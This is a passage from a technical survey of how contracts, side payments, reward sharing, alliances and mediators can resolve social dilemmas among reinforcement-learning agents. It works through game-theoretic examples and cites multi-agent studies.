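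The researchers tested this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the pair earns 0.8 less each time a coin goes to the wrong agent. The principal's objective weighted the agents' total reward ten times as heavily as the principal's own payments.

During training, the agents reached the same welfare as fully cooperative agents, and the principal paid out just over 30% of that welfare. The researchers then kept the principal's policy and trained new, independent agents from scratch. Welfare and payments stayed close to their earlier levels, and the new agents followed the principal's recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states. This is a more demanding test than MOCA's second phase, which evaluates each contract using the frozen policies from the first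 phase. However, the principal needed access to the agents' learned value estimates during its own training, and on a smaller grid it had to pay extra to keep agents from deviating.

Ivanov and colleagues also compared their principal with a simple rule, inspired by Christoffersen and colleagues, that pays out a constant share of welfare. With the same budget, the rule achieved much lower welfare because it paid too much in some states and too little in others. This result supports targeted payments over uniform ones, but it doesn't test MOCA, because the rule has no proposer or vote and the contracts in Cleanup and Harvest pay for particular acts.

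*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) also uses Cleanup. The game starts with five agents that harvest apples. A principal can recruit up to five cleaners and sets a tax that moves part of the harvesters' reward to the cleaners. The principal can evaluate a contract only by training a group of agents under it, so it uses a statistical model of past results to choose which contract to try next. It made 20 evaluations in each of five runs.

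The best contract recruited all five cleaners and taxed the harvesters at 4%. Each harvester's return rose from 30.27 without recruits to 49.96, while the cleaners' return was 0.28. The principal had to give recruits an expected return of at least zero, and they got little more than that, much like agents that accept a selfish proposer's offer. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the contract, since recruiting the cleaners also doubled the number of agents.

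These two studies independently support the idea that conditional payments can change what trained agents do. In both, a principal sets the terms and the agents never propose or vote on contracts, so neither study replicates MOCA's bargaining. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) applied contracting to generative agents in Minecraft and reported preliminary evidence that it helped, but their group overlaps with MOCA's, so this evidence is less independent.

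*Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* (Christoffersen, 2024) leaves larger groups to future work. Unanimous consent could become an obstacle in such groups even if agents know exactly how to act under every contract.

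## Contracts that fix actions: forming alliances in zero-sum games

Reward contracts are meant to raise welfare. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, so no contract can raise welfare. Players may still want to bind themselves, because in a game with three or more players, two can gain together at the expense of the rest. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, examined why learning agents fail to form such alliances. They then gave the agents action contracts, under which the environment forces them to make the moves they promised.

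### A social dilemma inside a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players have no reason to cooperate, since whatever one wins the other loses. Each player also has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average result against any opponent, so it can ignore how the opponent chooses its actions. Neither is true with three players.

Hughes and colleagues look for a dilemma among three players by fixing the policy of one, the "stubborn" player. The other two then face a two-player game in which their joint reward can vary, because the stubborn player's reward offsets it. Suppose each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect, while a lone defector gets T and its partner gets S. The pair face a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S and they have a reason to defect, either greed (T is greater than R) or fear (P is greater than S). A social dilemma of this kind inside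 a zero-sum game is an alliance dilemma. It is strict if 2R is also greater than T + S, so that the pair earn more by both cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other.

The researchers generated 1,000 symmetric games with three players and two actions, 0 and 1. The players divide a total reward of 1, so each game is constant-sum and strategically the same as a zero-sum game. If all three choose the same action, they get 1/3 each. Otherwise the odd one out gets x if it played 1 and y if it played 0, and the other two split the remainder. For each game, they tried 11 policies for the stubborn player, from never playing 0 to always playing it. They found an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games and a strict one in 12%. Dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player's behaviour was more predictable.

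A short calculation gives nearly the same figures. Against a player that never changes its action, the other two face a dilemma if x and y are both above 1/3 or both below it, and the dilemma is strict only when both are below. If x and y are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, 5/9 of games (56%) have a dilemma and 1/9 (11%) have a strict one. In this small family, alliance dilemmas arise whenever standing out from the others is reliably good or reliably bad. These figures don't show how often dilemmas arise in larger games.

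### Odd One Out and Matching

In Odd One Out, a player wins the whole reward if its action differs from the other two players' actions. If all three choose the same action, they share the reward equally. Suppose the stubborn player always plays 0. The other two can match it by playing 0 or refuse to match it by playing 1, with these rewards:

| | Partner matches | Partner does not match |
| --- | --- | --- |
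| **Agent matches** | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent does not match** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each of the pair matches the stubborn player with probability p, independently of the other. If neither matches, the stubborn player is the odd one out and takes everything. Both match with probability p², and the pair then get 2/3 between them. Exactly one matches with probability 2p(1 − p), and the pair then get 1 between them. Their expected joint return is therefore (2/3)p² + 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 3/4. Each then gets 3/8 on average, a little more than an equal share of 1/3.

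Selfish learners don't stay there. When its partner matches three times out of four, an agent gets 3/4 by never matching and 1/4 by always matching, so each agent's learning algorithm lowers its probability of matching. The incentive to match less never reverses, though it weakens as the partner matches less, because an agent whose partner never matches gets 0 either way. In Hughes and colleagues' simulations, both learners moved towards never matching, which leaves them with 0 and the stubborn player with 1.

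The pair could do better than 3/8 by taking turns. If exactly one of them matched in each round, they would always win the whole reward and average 1/2 each. Two agents that randomise separately can't do this, because they sometimes both match and sometimes both refuse. They need to agree on who matches in each round.

Matching reverses the rule, so the odd player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. The two learners do best if both avoid the stubborn player's action, which makes the stubborn player the odd one. A learner that avoids it alone is the odd one and gets 0. If its partner avoids the action with probability q, a learner's expected payoff is q/2 for avoiding it too and q/2 + (1 − q)/3 for copying it. Copying has the higher expected payoff for any q below 1. From every starting point except the alliance itself, the learners ended up copying the stubborn player and getting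 1/3 each.

An assurance about the partner's move would be enough to sustain the alliance in Matching, where fear undermines it, but not in Odd One Out, where greed does.

### The chip-giving game

Hughes and colleagues next built a longer game. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. After 15 turns nobody has any of their own chips left, and whoever holds the most chips received from others wins a reward of 1. Players that tie for first share the reward.

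Giving a chip away never increases the giver's own total, so a player gains from it only if another player gives one in return. If everyone discards everything, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. If two players agree to exchange a chip while the third discards, those two get 1/2 each. But if one of them gives its chip and the other then discards, the second player wins the whole reward and the first gets 0. Players therefore have both greed and fear as motives to discard. Discarding throughout is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

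Three independent learners reached this equilibrium quickly. At first they gave varying amounts, because their networks started from random settings, but then giving fell to zero and the games ended in three-way draws. The researchers next replaced one learner with a simple program that copied another learner's actions. The copied learner learned to give chips to the program, and the two shared the reward. The remaining learner got nothing, and its moves became random once they no longer affected its reward. So the algorithm could learn to give when a partner reliably returned chips, but learners starting from scratch didn't reliably return each other's chips.

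Later work with a richer game doesn't settle whether better-trained agents would form alliances. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained agents on a four-player chip game that John Nash and three colleagues designed around alliances and betrayal. They removed the negotiation and rewarded agents for making legal moves in short games. The agents earned about half the maximum reward, but that score mostly measures whether they had learned the rules.

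### Binding by identical offers

Hughes and colleagues added a contract channel to the game to let agents form alliances. At every step, each agent either makes no offer or names a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two agents make offers with identical terms, the contract binds both. No agent has the role of proposer, and there is no separate vote.

The environment enforces the contract by masking actions. An agent's network normally scores every available action and turns the scores into probabilities. The mask removes every action except the promised one, so the agent takes that action with certainty. Unlike a reward contract, this leaves the agent's reward function unchanged. A second output of the same network chooses the offers, and training adjusts both outputs using only the game's rewards.

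Agents can come across these contracts by chance. With three actions for each party and two possible partners, an agent can offer any of 18 contracts or make no offer. Two agents choosing at random would agree on a contract about 2.5% of the time. Over thousands of games, this gives them plenty of practice at exchanging chips with a partner that cannot cheat.

In one experiment, only two of the three agents could make contracts. They learned to sign with each other and consistently achieved a two-way draw, which left the third with nothing. In another, all three could make contracts, and their rewards fluctuated throughout training as they competed to sign them, while discards fell and the number of contracts rose. Over 50 evaluation games, agents that signed more contracts also collected more chips. This correlation isn't very informative, because each party to an enforced exchange receives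 a chip by construction.

The rules of the game explain why three contracting agents don't settle into a draw. Suppose they exchange chips one for one for as long as any two of them have chips left. When trading stops, at least two agents have used up all five of their chips, so each of those two has received five. The third must have received four or fewer and loses, because a third five would bring the total to 15, and one-for-one exchanges always move an even number of chips. Every agent therefore wants to be among the first to use up its chips, and each contract it signs with one rival takes a chance to trade away from the other.

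### A deadline and a penalty

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that masking an agent's actions is an invasive way to enforce a promise. It also works only for promises that agents carry out at once. Their softer version, which resembles contract law, gives an agent six steps after signing to take the promised action. If it fails, it receives a reward of −1, a penalty equal in size to the whole prize. It is then free to sign again. Breaking its side of an exchange can raise an agent's reward from 1/2 to 1 at best, so the penalty should outweigh the gain from a deliberate breach.

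Despite this, agents trained from scratch learn never to sign. An agent can avoid the penalty by keeping every contract or by making none. An untrained agent moves at random and often fails to do what it promised. If each step is one player's turn, it has two turns before the deadline, and with three possible moves it misses the promised one both times with probability 4/9. The average penalty for signing is then 0.44, more than the 1/3 it could expect from a three-way draw. The agent learns to refuse contracts long before it plays well enough to keep them. Once it can keep them, it no longer makes offers, so it never discovers that they have become worthwhile.

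The researchers fixed this by forcing agents to sign some contracts during training. Whenever two agents have no contract in force, the training program picks a random contract and makes each agent offer it with a probability of at least 0.5, so both offer it, and thereby sign it, at least a quarter of the time. Since agents can no longer avoid the penalty by refusing to sign, they have to learn to keep their promises. Once they do, signing no longer leads to penalties, and they can learn which contracts to seek. The researchers measured the results in separate games with no forced signing. MOCA later imposed random contracts during training for a similar reason.

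The agents began by discarding their chips. The first contracts they signed were mutual promises not to give chips, probably because agents that already discard everything can keep such a promise without changing their behaviour. Later they discovered contracts to exchange chips, and from then on they competed to form two-player alliances.

They still exchanged fewer chips than agents under full enforcement. Hughes and colleagues think this is because agents sometimes broke their contracts, which left some of the original fear and greed in place. The penalty's design may also contribute because, unlike the transfer in a reward contract, it gives nothing to the exploited partner, which has already handed over a chip. Some later designs also leave the partner uncompensated. In one version of the chip-trading game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), for example,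 a language-model agent that can't deliver a promised chip immediately scores 0.

### What happens to the excluded player

An alliance in the chip-giving game raises two players' rewards from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers the third's from 1/3 to 0. The excluded player cannot veto the alliance, because an action contract needs consent only from its parties. Under a reward contract, it would have had a veto.

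Hughes and colleagues liken the flow of chips to economic output, which is zero without contracts and rises once agents can trust each other, though they warn that the game is only a toy model. The comparison makes the alliances look more beneficial than they are. Chips matter in this game only for deciding who wins, and the players always divide a total reward of 1, so more trade can make some players better off only by making others worse off.

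An alliance can hurt an outsider even when the outsider plays well. In Matching, suppose two allies toss a coin before each round and both play the action it selects. The outsider can't see the coin, so whatever it does, it matches them half the time and averages 1/6 instead of 1/3. In Odd One Out, the allies can choose opposite actions, so the outsider always matches one of them and never wins.

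*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that in some symmetric zero-sum games, no strategy can guarantee a player an equal share if its opponents may play differently from each other, even if they choose their actions independently. One of its examples, a three-player majority vote, is Matching with the rewards rescaled. In other games, a player can guarantee its equal share even against all the others acting as a bloc. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) shows that this is possible in a finite symmetric zero-sum game exactly when the game has a symmetric equilibrium that no group could gain by leaving together.

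Being excluded from deals can hurt a player even when nobody enforces them. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents played a four-player war game based on *Risk*, in which players make private, non-binding deals but only one can win. Across 162 starting positions, an ordinary agent won 22.2% of games, while an agent that could neither start nor receive negotiations won 12.3%. An agent told to deal with only one opponent kept 77.0% of its agreements, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary agent. It won 16.7% of games, though its lower win rate could be due to chance. An agent told to deceive where necessary won 32.7%, so in this game the ability to change allies seems to have been worth at least as much as a reputation for loyalty.

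These agents followed prompts and did not learn their alliances through training, so the experiment complements the chip-giving results but does not replicate them. Few studies have followed up directly on this work. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes coalition formation as missing from research on language models in strategic games, but it studies teams based on the agents' abilities, with no rival to exclude.

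### What an action contract cannot pay for

Christoffersen and colleagues object that agents sign action contracts only when every signatory gains in the game's original rewards. That condition holds in the chip-giving game, where both allies move from 1/3 to 1/2. It fails when the most valuable action helps one agent but hurts another, and the agent it helps has no useful action to offer in return.

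In their traffic simulation, an ambulance approaches a merge behind a line of slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 in reward for every step it takes to get through, while each car loses only 1 per step. Welfare is highest if the cars let the ambulance pass, but a car that waits is worse off, and no manoeuvre by the ambulance could make up for the delay. The ambulance would have to transfer some of its reward to the cars, which requires a reward contract because an action contract does not allow transfers.

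The objection is weaker for agreements that last several steps, because agents can then accept a loss now in return for a gain later. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2025) tested this in a repeated two-player game. If only one agent yields, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Otherwise both get 0. No agent would sign a contract to yield once, but a two-step contract to take turns gives each a net gain of 1. Agents that could commit to several steps at a time learned to alternate, while agents trained with the other methods tested did much worse.

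Christoffersen and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in claiming that no agent in Cleanup would ever sign a contract to clean the river. An agreement to take turns cleaning could leave every agent that signs it better off than having no apples. Agents that meet only once, like the ambulance and the cars, can't make such an agreement because they have no later turn to offer in exchange.

Zhu and colleagues also made agreement easier to reach by no longer requiring agents to propose identical terms. Each agent proposes only its own next action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment enforces the plan. Otherwise, everyone acts freely. In training, each agent also takes account of how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit, instead of treating them as part of the environment. In a public goods game with up to ten agents,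 the agents agreed to over 99% of joint proposals. For that result, training included a penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off, so the proposers were not learning from their own rewards alone.

In the same study, MOCA ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Christoffersen and colleagues had found that it reached full cooperation. Zhu and colleagues attribute the defection to the lack of a specially chosen contract space and hand-written rules. If they are right, their result confirms how much MOCA depends on the designer's choices rather than refuting reward contracts.

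Action contracts need design work too. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that in Cleanup, the designer would have to program the cleaning behaviour that an action contract enforces, whereas agents under a reward contract learn it themselves. If agents write contracts over single moves, they have far more terms to agree on. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that an agent would need to know which contracts it would accept for every joint action in every state, and that any cost of writing a contract would recur at each step. Hughes and colleagues expected this difficulty in larger, spatial environments. They suggested writing contracts about broader features of the environment's state, or having allies defer to a central agent's policy.

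## Gifts, promised payments and how much reward must be shared

Reward contracts need everyone's acceptance, and contracts over single moves need terms for a great many situations. Agents can also transfer reward in simpler ways. An agent can make a gift, which binds nobody, or promise, without asking anyone, to reward another agent for acting in a certain way. It can learn a rule for rewarding others as it observes their actions. A group can also agree before play that each member will pass on a fixed share of its reward.

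### Gifts

Lupu and Precup introduced gifting to multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 by giving agents an extra action that rewards another agent. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses what the recipient gains. In the budget version, each agent has a fixed amount per episode that it can only give away, so giving does not reduce its own reward.

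In a one-shot game, a selfish agent never makes a zero-sum gift in equilibrium, because whatever the others do, it would be better off by the amount of the gift if it took the same action and gave nothing. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) use this in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* to prove that adding gifts leaves a game's pure equilibria (those in which no agent randomises) unchanged. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection without gifts is still the only equilibrium. Letting agents give after they have seen each other's moves doesn't help, because a selfish agent gains nothing by rewarding cooperation that has already happened, and its partner can foresee this.

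When a game has several equilibria, gifts can still affect which one learners reach. Wang and colleagues used the Stag Hunt, in which two agents get 2 each if they hunt together, and an agent that forages always gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. At −6, hunting is better only if the partner hunts more than seven times out of eight, so most learners end up foraging.

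Wang and colleagues argue that a gift makes hunting less risky for the agent that receives it. But in a one-shot game the gift arrives whether the recipient hunts or forages, so it can't change which action earns more. In their mathematical model of learning, the reward the giver loses seems to better explain why gifts lead to more hunting. Suppose both agents hunt 80% of the time. Hunting then earns 0.4 on average and foraging earns 1, so without gifts the agents shift towards foraging. Now suppose each agent also gives away 10 half the time, whichever action it takes. Giving lowers its average reward so much that both hunting and foraging without giving are well above that average. The learning algorithm strengthens an action according to how often the agent takes it and how far it beats the agent's average, so hunting without giving, which is four times as common, increases more than foraging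 without giving. By the time the agents have stopped giving, they may hunt often enough for hunting to be the better choice.

In Stag Hunt experiments with 1,024 runs per setting, gifts of 10 raised the share of runs that ended in joint hunting from 0% to 19.0% in the riskiest version of the game and from 8.6% to 21.4% in the middle one. In the least risky version, the share fell from 25.4% to 22.0%, possibly because the extra actions made exploration harder. With four agents, the share rose only from 5.1% to 7.4%. Most runs still failed to reach joint hunting, even though it is already a good equilibrium of the game without gifts.

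In repeated games, an agent can make its next action depend on whether it received a gift. Wang and colleagues note that this can create new equilibria, but they tested it only briefly.

### Promises to pay

A binding promise differs from a gift because the agent makes it before play and can attach conditions. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma promises to pay its partner 1.5 if the partner cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one defects, it pays the other 1.5. The rewards are the same as under the reward contract with a transfer of 1.5, so both agents cooperate.

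However, each agent chooses its own promise. If one agent cuts its promise to 1.2, its partner still gains by cooperating, and the agent keeps an extra 0.3. The same incentive pushes both promises down to 1, where each agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If indifferent agents cooperate, these promises are stable, because neither agent could get more than 2 by changing its promise.

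They are only just stable, however. Suppose a lone defector earned 3.5 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation would still produce the most welfare, but the first agent could now do better by promising instead to hand back anything the second agent pays it, and to pay the second agent 1.01 if the second cooperates while the first defects. The first agent then prefers to defect whatever its partner does. Against a cooperator, defecting earns it 3.5 − 1.01 = 2.49 and cooperating earns it 2. The second agent can foresee this and still cooperates, because cooperating earns it 1.01 and defecting earns it 1. The first agent gains 0.49, and welfare falls from 4 to 3.5.

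The second agent could do the same to the first, so a stable pair of promises would have to give each agent at least 2.49. The agents can earn at most 4 together, so no fixed pair of promises is stable in this game.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied promises of this kind in general and found that they don't always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everyone has complete information and contracting is free. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken in which a promise to pay the other player can work as a threat. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Welfare is highest, at 3, if the first driver swerves and gets 1. But the first driver can promise to pay the other 20 in exactly that outcome. Swerving would then cost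 the first driver so much that it will certainly go straight, so the other driver swerves. The first driver gets 2 and never has to pay, and the other gets nothing.

### Making promises in small steps

One repair is to have agents take turns making offers. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can then reach some efficient outcomes that simultaneous offers rule out.

Another repair lets any player cancel all the promises before play begins. Geffner and colleagues show that this "rollback" vote can support any division of the maximum welfare that leaves every player better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. The vote restores the consent that reward contracts require, but it also lets players void each other's binding promises, which Geffner and colleagues consider unrealistic.

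In their own proposal, players build up their promises over several rounds. In each round, a player can add only a small amount to what it will pay in any given outcome. It can promise the money to another player or promise to destroy it. All players see the new promises and vote on whether to hold another round, and a single vote to stop ends the process. Promises already made stay in force.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector earns 3.5, the procedure could work as follows with a limit of 0.1 per round.

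1. In each round, each agent promises to destroy another 0.1 of its own reward if it defects alone.
2. After 16 rounds, a lone defector would keep only 1.9. Cooperating with a cooperator earns 2, so both agents stop promising and cooperate.
3. If either agent departs from this plan along the way, the other votes to stop, and both defect for at most 1 each.

The threat in the last step is credible because mutual defection stays an equilibrium throughout. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0, and a promise of 0.1 is too small to make that attractive. The limit also prevents either agent from promising the 1.01 that upset the earlier arrangement. The threat also depends on the agents promising to destroy reward rather than pay each other. If a lone defector had to pay its partner, then after more than ten rounds an agent would earn over 1 by cooperating with a defector, and the threat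 would no longer work. Since both agents cooperate in the end, they never destroy any reward.

Geffner and colleagues prove that a procedure like this exists for nearly every finite game. The result relies on an equilibrium of the original game that small changes in the rewards would not eliminate. For any division of the maximum welfare that gives every player more than this equilibrium does, the procedure has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly that division, as long as the limit per round is small enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will find the subgame-perfect equilibrium. They have to agree on a division and follow a long sequence of steps, and halving the limit roughly doubles the number of rounds. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default division, such as an equal split, but did not test the procedure with learning agents.

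### Agents that learn what to pay

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a second neural network for rewarding the others. The network takes the agent's own observation and everyone else's actions as input, and outputs a reward for each of the other agents between zero and a fixed maximum.

An agent that treats giving as one more action, as in gifting, will have trouble learning to give, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually several episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what happens in the same episode, so the payment counts as a pure loss to the giver. Yang and colleagues therefore train the giving network differently.

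1. The agents play an episode and reward one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more, counting the rewards it received from others.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver works out how its payments changed the others' updates and how those changes affected its own reward from the environment. It then adjusts its giving network to increase that reward, less a charge for what it paid in the first episode.

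One test of the method used the Escape Room, where an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while another agent holds a lever. An agent loses 1 for moving to the lever, so two agents can earn at most 9 between them. Agents trained with the new method came close to this in 20 runs, and three-agent groups came close to their maximum of 8. Ordinary learners lost reward overall. Learners with an extra action for giving reward to others sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

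In two-agent Cleanup, one agent learned to clean the river while the other ate nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of a centrally trained pair on both a 7 × 7 and a 10 × 10 map. At several points in training, the harvester paid more for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing, but after 40,000 episodes it paid for misses too. Its real partner had probably stopped missing by then, so the harvester had little reason to keep distinguishing misses from successful cleaning.

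These results look somewhat better than they would with real transfers, because an agent learning how to act counts the rewards it receives but not the ones it gives away. The charge for giving affects only the network that decides what to give. The Cleanup scores also count only apples, so they don't show how much the harvester had left after rewarding the cleaner. If the charge is too high, an agent may stop giving before it can learn what giving achieves, which Yang and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

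Nothing binds the giver to keep giving rewards, and the recipient can't refuse them. An agent that can influence how others learn will not necessarily do so for mutual benefit. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated and their agent defected. When two of their agents played each other, both cooperated.

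The method also requires a giver to know or estimate its partners' observations, actions and rewards, and to know that they are reinforcement learners. A version that estimated its partners' policies from their behaviour still solved the Escape Room, though it learned more slowly.

### Exchanging fixed shares of reward

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* proposes a simpler arrangement, in which the agents make one decision before play. Each of n agents agrees to keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. If r_i is agent i's reward in the game, its reward after the exchange is

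r′_i = s r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

The agreement doesn't mention actions. It works by giving every agent a stake in how well the others do.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs an agent 1 and earns its partner 2. After the exchange, the agent bears only s of the cost and receives 1 − s of its partner's gain. Cooperating therefore changes its reward by 2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s, whatever its partner does. This is positive if s is below two-thirds. At s = 0.6, the rewards are:

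| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

The game's self-interest level is the largest share of their reward that agents can keep while cooperation remains stable. Here it is two-thirds, so each agent must give away one-third. At exactly two-thirds, agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they need to give slightly more. When both cooperate, they give each other equal amounts, so both still end with 2.

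An agent can gain by sharing its reward even if its partner shares nothing. If it promises the partner a little over half, the partner does better by cooperating. The first agent then defects, earns 3 and keeps almost 1.5, compared with 1 if it had shared nothing. If it promised only a third, the partner would still defect.

### Larger and unequal groups

In larger groups, agents usually have to share more. Suppose that cooperating still reduces an agent's own reward by 1 and produces 2 for others, but the 2 is now split evenly among everyone else. Each of the others gains little and passes back only a small part of that gain. The formula in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* gives a self-interest level of 2/(n + 1) for this game, which approaches zero as the group grows.

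This assumes that each agent shares equally with all the others. The paper also defines a general self-interest level, which lets each agent choose whom to share with. It measures how much of its own reward the agent with the smallest remaining share can keep. Suppose the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. Each agent then needs to share only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, and can keep two-thirds of its reward however large the ring is.

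| Number of agents | Share kept if cooperation benefits everyone | Share kept in a ring, sharing with one neighbour | Share kept if all reward is split equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The last column is a lower limit. An agent that keeps 1/n of its own reward and receives 1/n of everyone else's earns 1/n of total welfare, so it always gains by raising welfare.

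Targeted sharing also helps in games with irregular rewards. In one three-player example, agents could keep 0.487 of their reward if they chose whom to share with, but only 0.364 if they had to share equally. Linear programming can find the best arrangement, but the computation roughly triples with each extra player. With 17 players, it took a laptop 86 seconds.

Unequal rewards raise a question of fairness. Suppose two players earn 9 and 3 when both cooperate. To make the second cooperate, the first needs to give it only 1/18 of its reward. But the first must give up more than that, because it would prefer to defect if it kept the rest. If the surplus goes to the second player, both end with 6, and the first may object that it has lost a third of its reward. The paper suggests paying the surplus to a neutral party, which would return it only to players that cooperated. In its example, this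 leaves them with 8 and 4. The self-interest level gives no basis for choosing between the two divisions.

### Estimating the level in Markov games

Environments such as Cleanup have too many possible policies to list, so the level can't be calculated directly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training agents. They first train agents on their own rewards, adding one player at a time, so that the agents learn how the environment works but behave selfishly. They then lower s in steps and continue training. Their estimate is the largest s at which total reward is not statistically worse than the best they observed. Starting from selfish behaviour makes the test harder because agents have to abandon habits that used to earn them reward.

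The experiments used five training runs in each of three environments. In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents, the self-interest level was between 0.29 and 0.33. Mean total reward was 295 when agents kept a third of their reward and 540 when they kept 0.29. An agent that keeps 0.29 values its own apple 2.5 times as much as an apple eaten by any one of the others. In Clean Up, also with seven agents, the level was between 0.25 and 0.29, and an agent that keeps 0.25 values its own apple twice as much as one eaten by any other agent.

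Sharing also changed how agents divided the work in Clean Up. In a recorded run, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start, left once apples appeared and returned only after the apples had stopped growing. After training with exchange, one of them cleaned full time. It ate no apples, and all its reward came from its share of what the others ate.

These estimates depend on the training method and the statistical test. In Clean Up, the result at s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues counted any result with a p-value below 0.1 as worse than the best. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have been one step higher. Groups of agents that had previously only played alone also learned to cooperate at shares slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimates are therefore best read as the amount of sharing that gets these particular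 learners out of selfish habits.

In the third environment, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards didn't help. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, and shared kinds, which benefit the group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats the shared kinds earns more in the long run as others eat them too. The agents in the sharing experiment, which had trained with one player added at a time, had already learned this from their own rewards, so sharing gave them no new reason to cooperate. In a separate test, selfish agents that started training in the full group ate almost only red mushrooms, which makes the environment look like a social dilemma.

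### What a low level means for a designer

A low self-interest level means agents would need a large stake in each other's success before cooperation became worthwhile. The level should be compared with the equal split, 1/n, because large groups often have low levels even when the conflict is mild. In a group of seven, for example, a level of 0.25 is well above the equal split of 0.14.

The amount of reward that agents must share doesn't show how much welfare the group is losing, or whether another mechanism would work better. In the game where cooperation benefits everyone, 100 agents could keep only 2% of their reward under an equal exchange. Yet a reward contract that fined each defector slightly more than 1 would make cooperation worthwhile in a group of any size, and nobody would pay the fine if everyone cooperated. Fixed shares need much larger transfers because they don't depend on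 what anyone does, but they also don't require the designer to define or detect cooperation.

Sharing reward still requires a mechanism to measure each agent's reward and transfer the promised share, in a currency that all the agents value equally. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* does not specify this mechanism, but mentions courts, blockchain contracts and programs that act for the agents as possible enforcers.

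The agents must also be willing to share rewards. In the game of Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to swerve has no reason to share, because it can go straight and earn more. In larger groups, an agent may also refuse if the others would go ahead without it. Suppose four agents play the game in which cooperating costs 1 and spreads 2 over the others. If all four exchange rewards and cooperate, each gets 2. If only three do so, each of them gets 1.33, which is still more than the 1 each would get if everyone defected. The fourth defects and gets 3, so it would rather stay out. To get it to join, the others would have to commit to sharing nothing unless all four sign.

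## Mediators: delegating the choice to a third party

A mediator chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it. Its choices can depend on which agents have delegated, so it can make agents' cooperation depend on who else joins.

### What a mediator controls

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, define a mediator as a set of plans, one for every group of agents that might delegate. For each group C, the plan c_C gives the probability of each combination of actions for the group's members. If the agents in C delegate, the mediator draws their actions from c_C, and everyone else acts freely. The plans form a mediated equilibrium if no agent gains by acting for itself while all the others delegate. Agents could send the mediator more detailed messages, but Monderer and Tennenholtz show that any mediated equilibrium can work with agreement to delegate as the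 only message.

In this section, a mediator is a third party that acts for the agents that delegate to it and has no power over the others. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), describes it as a reliable party that can make offers but can't enforce behaviour. A referee, by contrast, applies rules to every player, and a central controller chooses everyone's actions without asking. A recommender only suggests actions, which agents can ignore, though some papers, including *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024), call it a mediator too.

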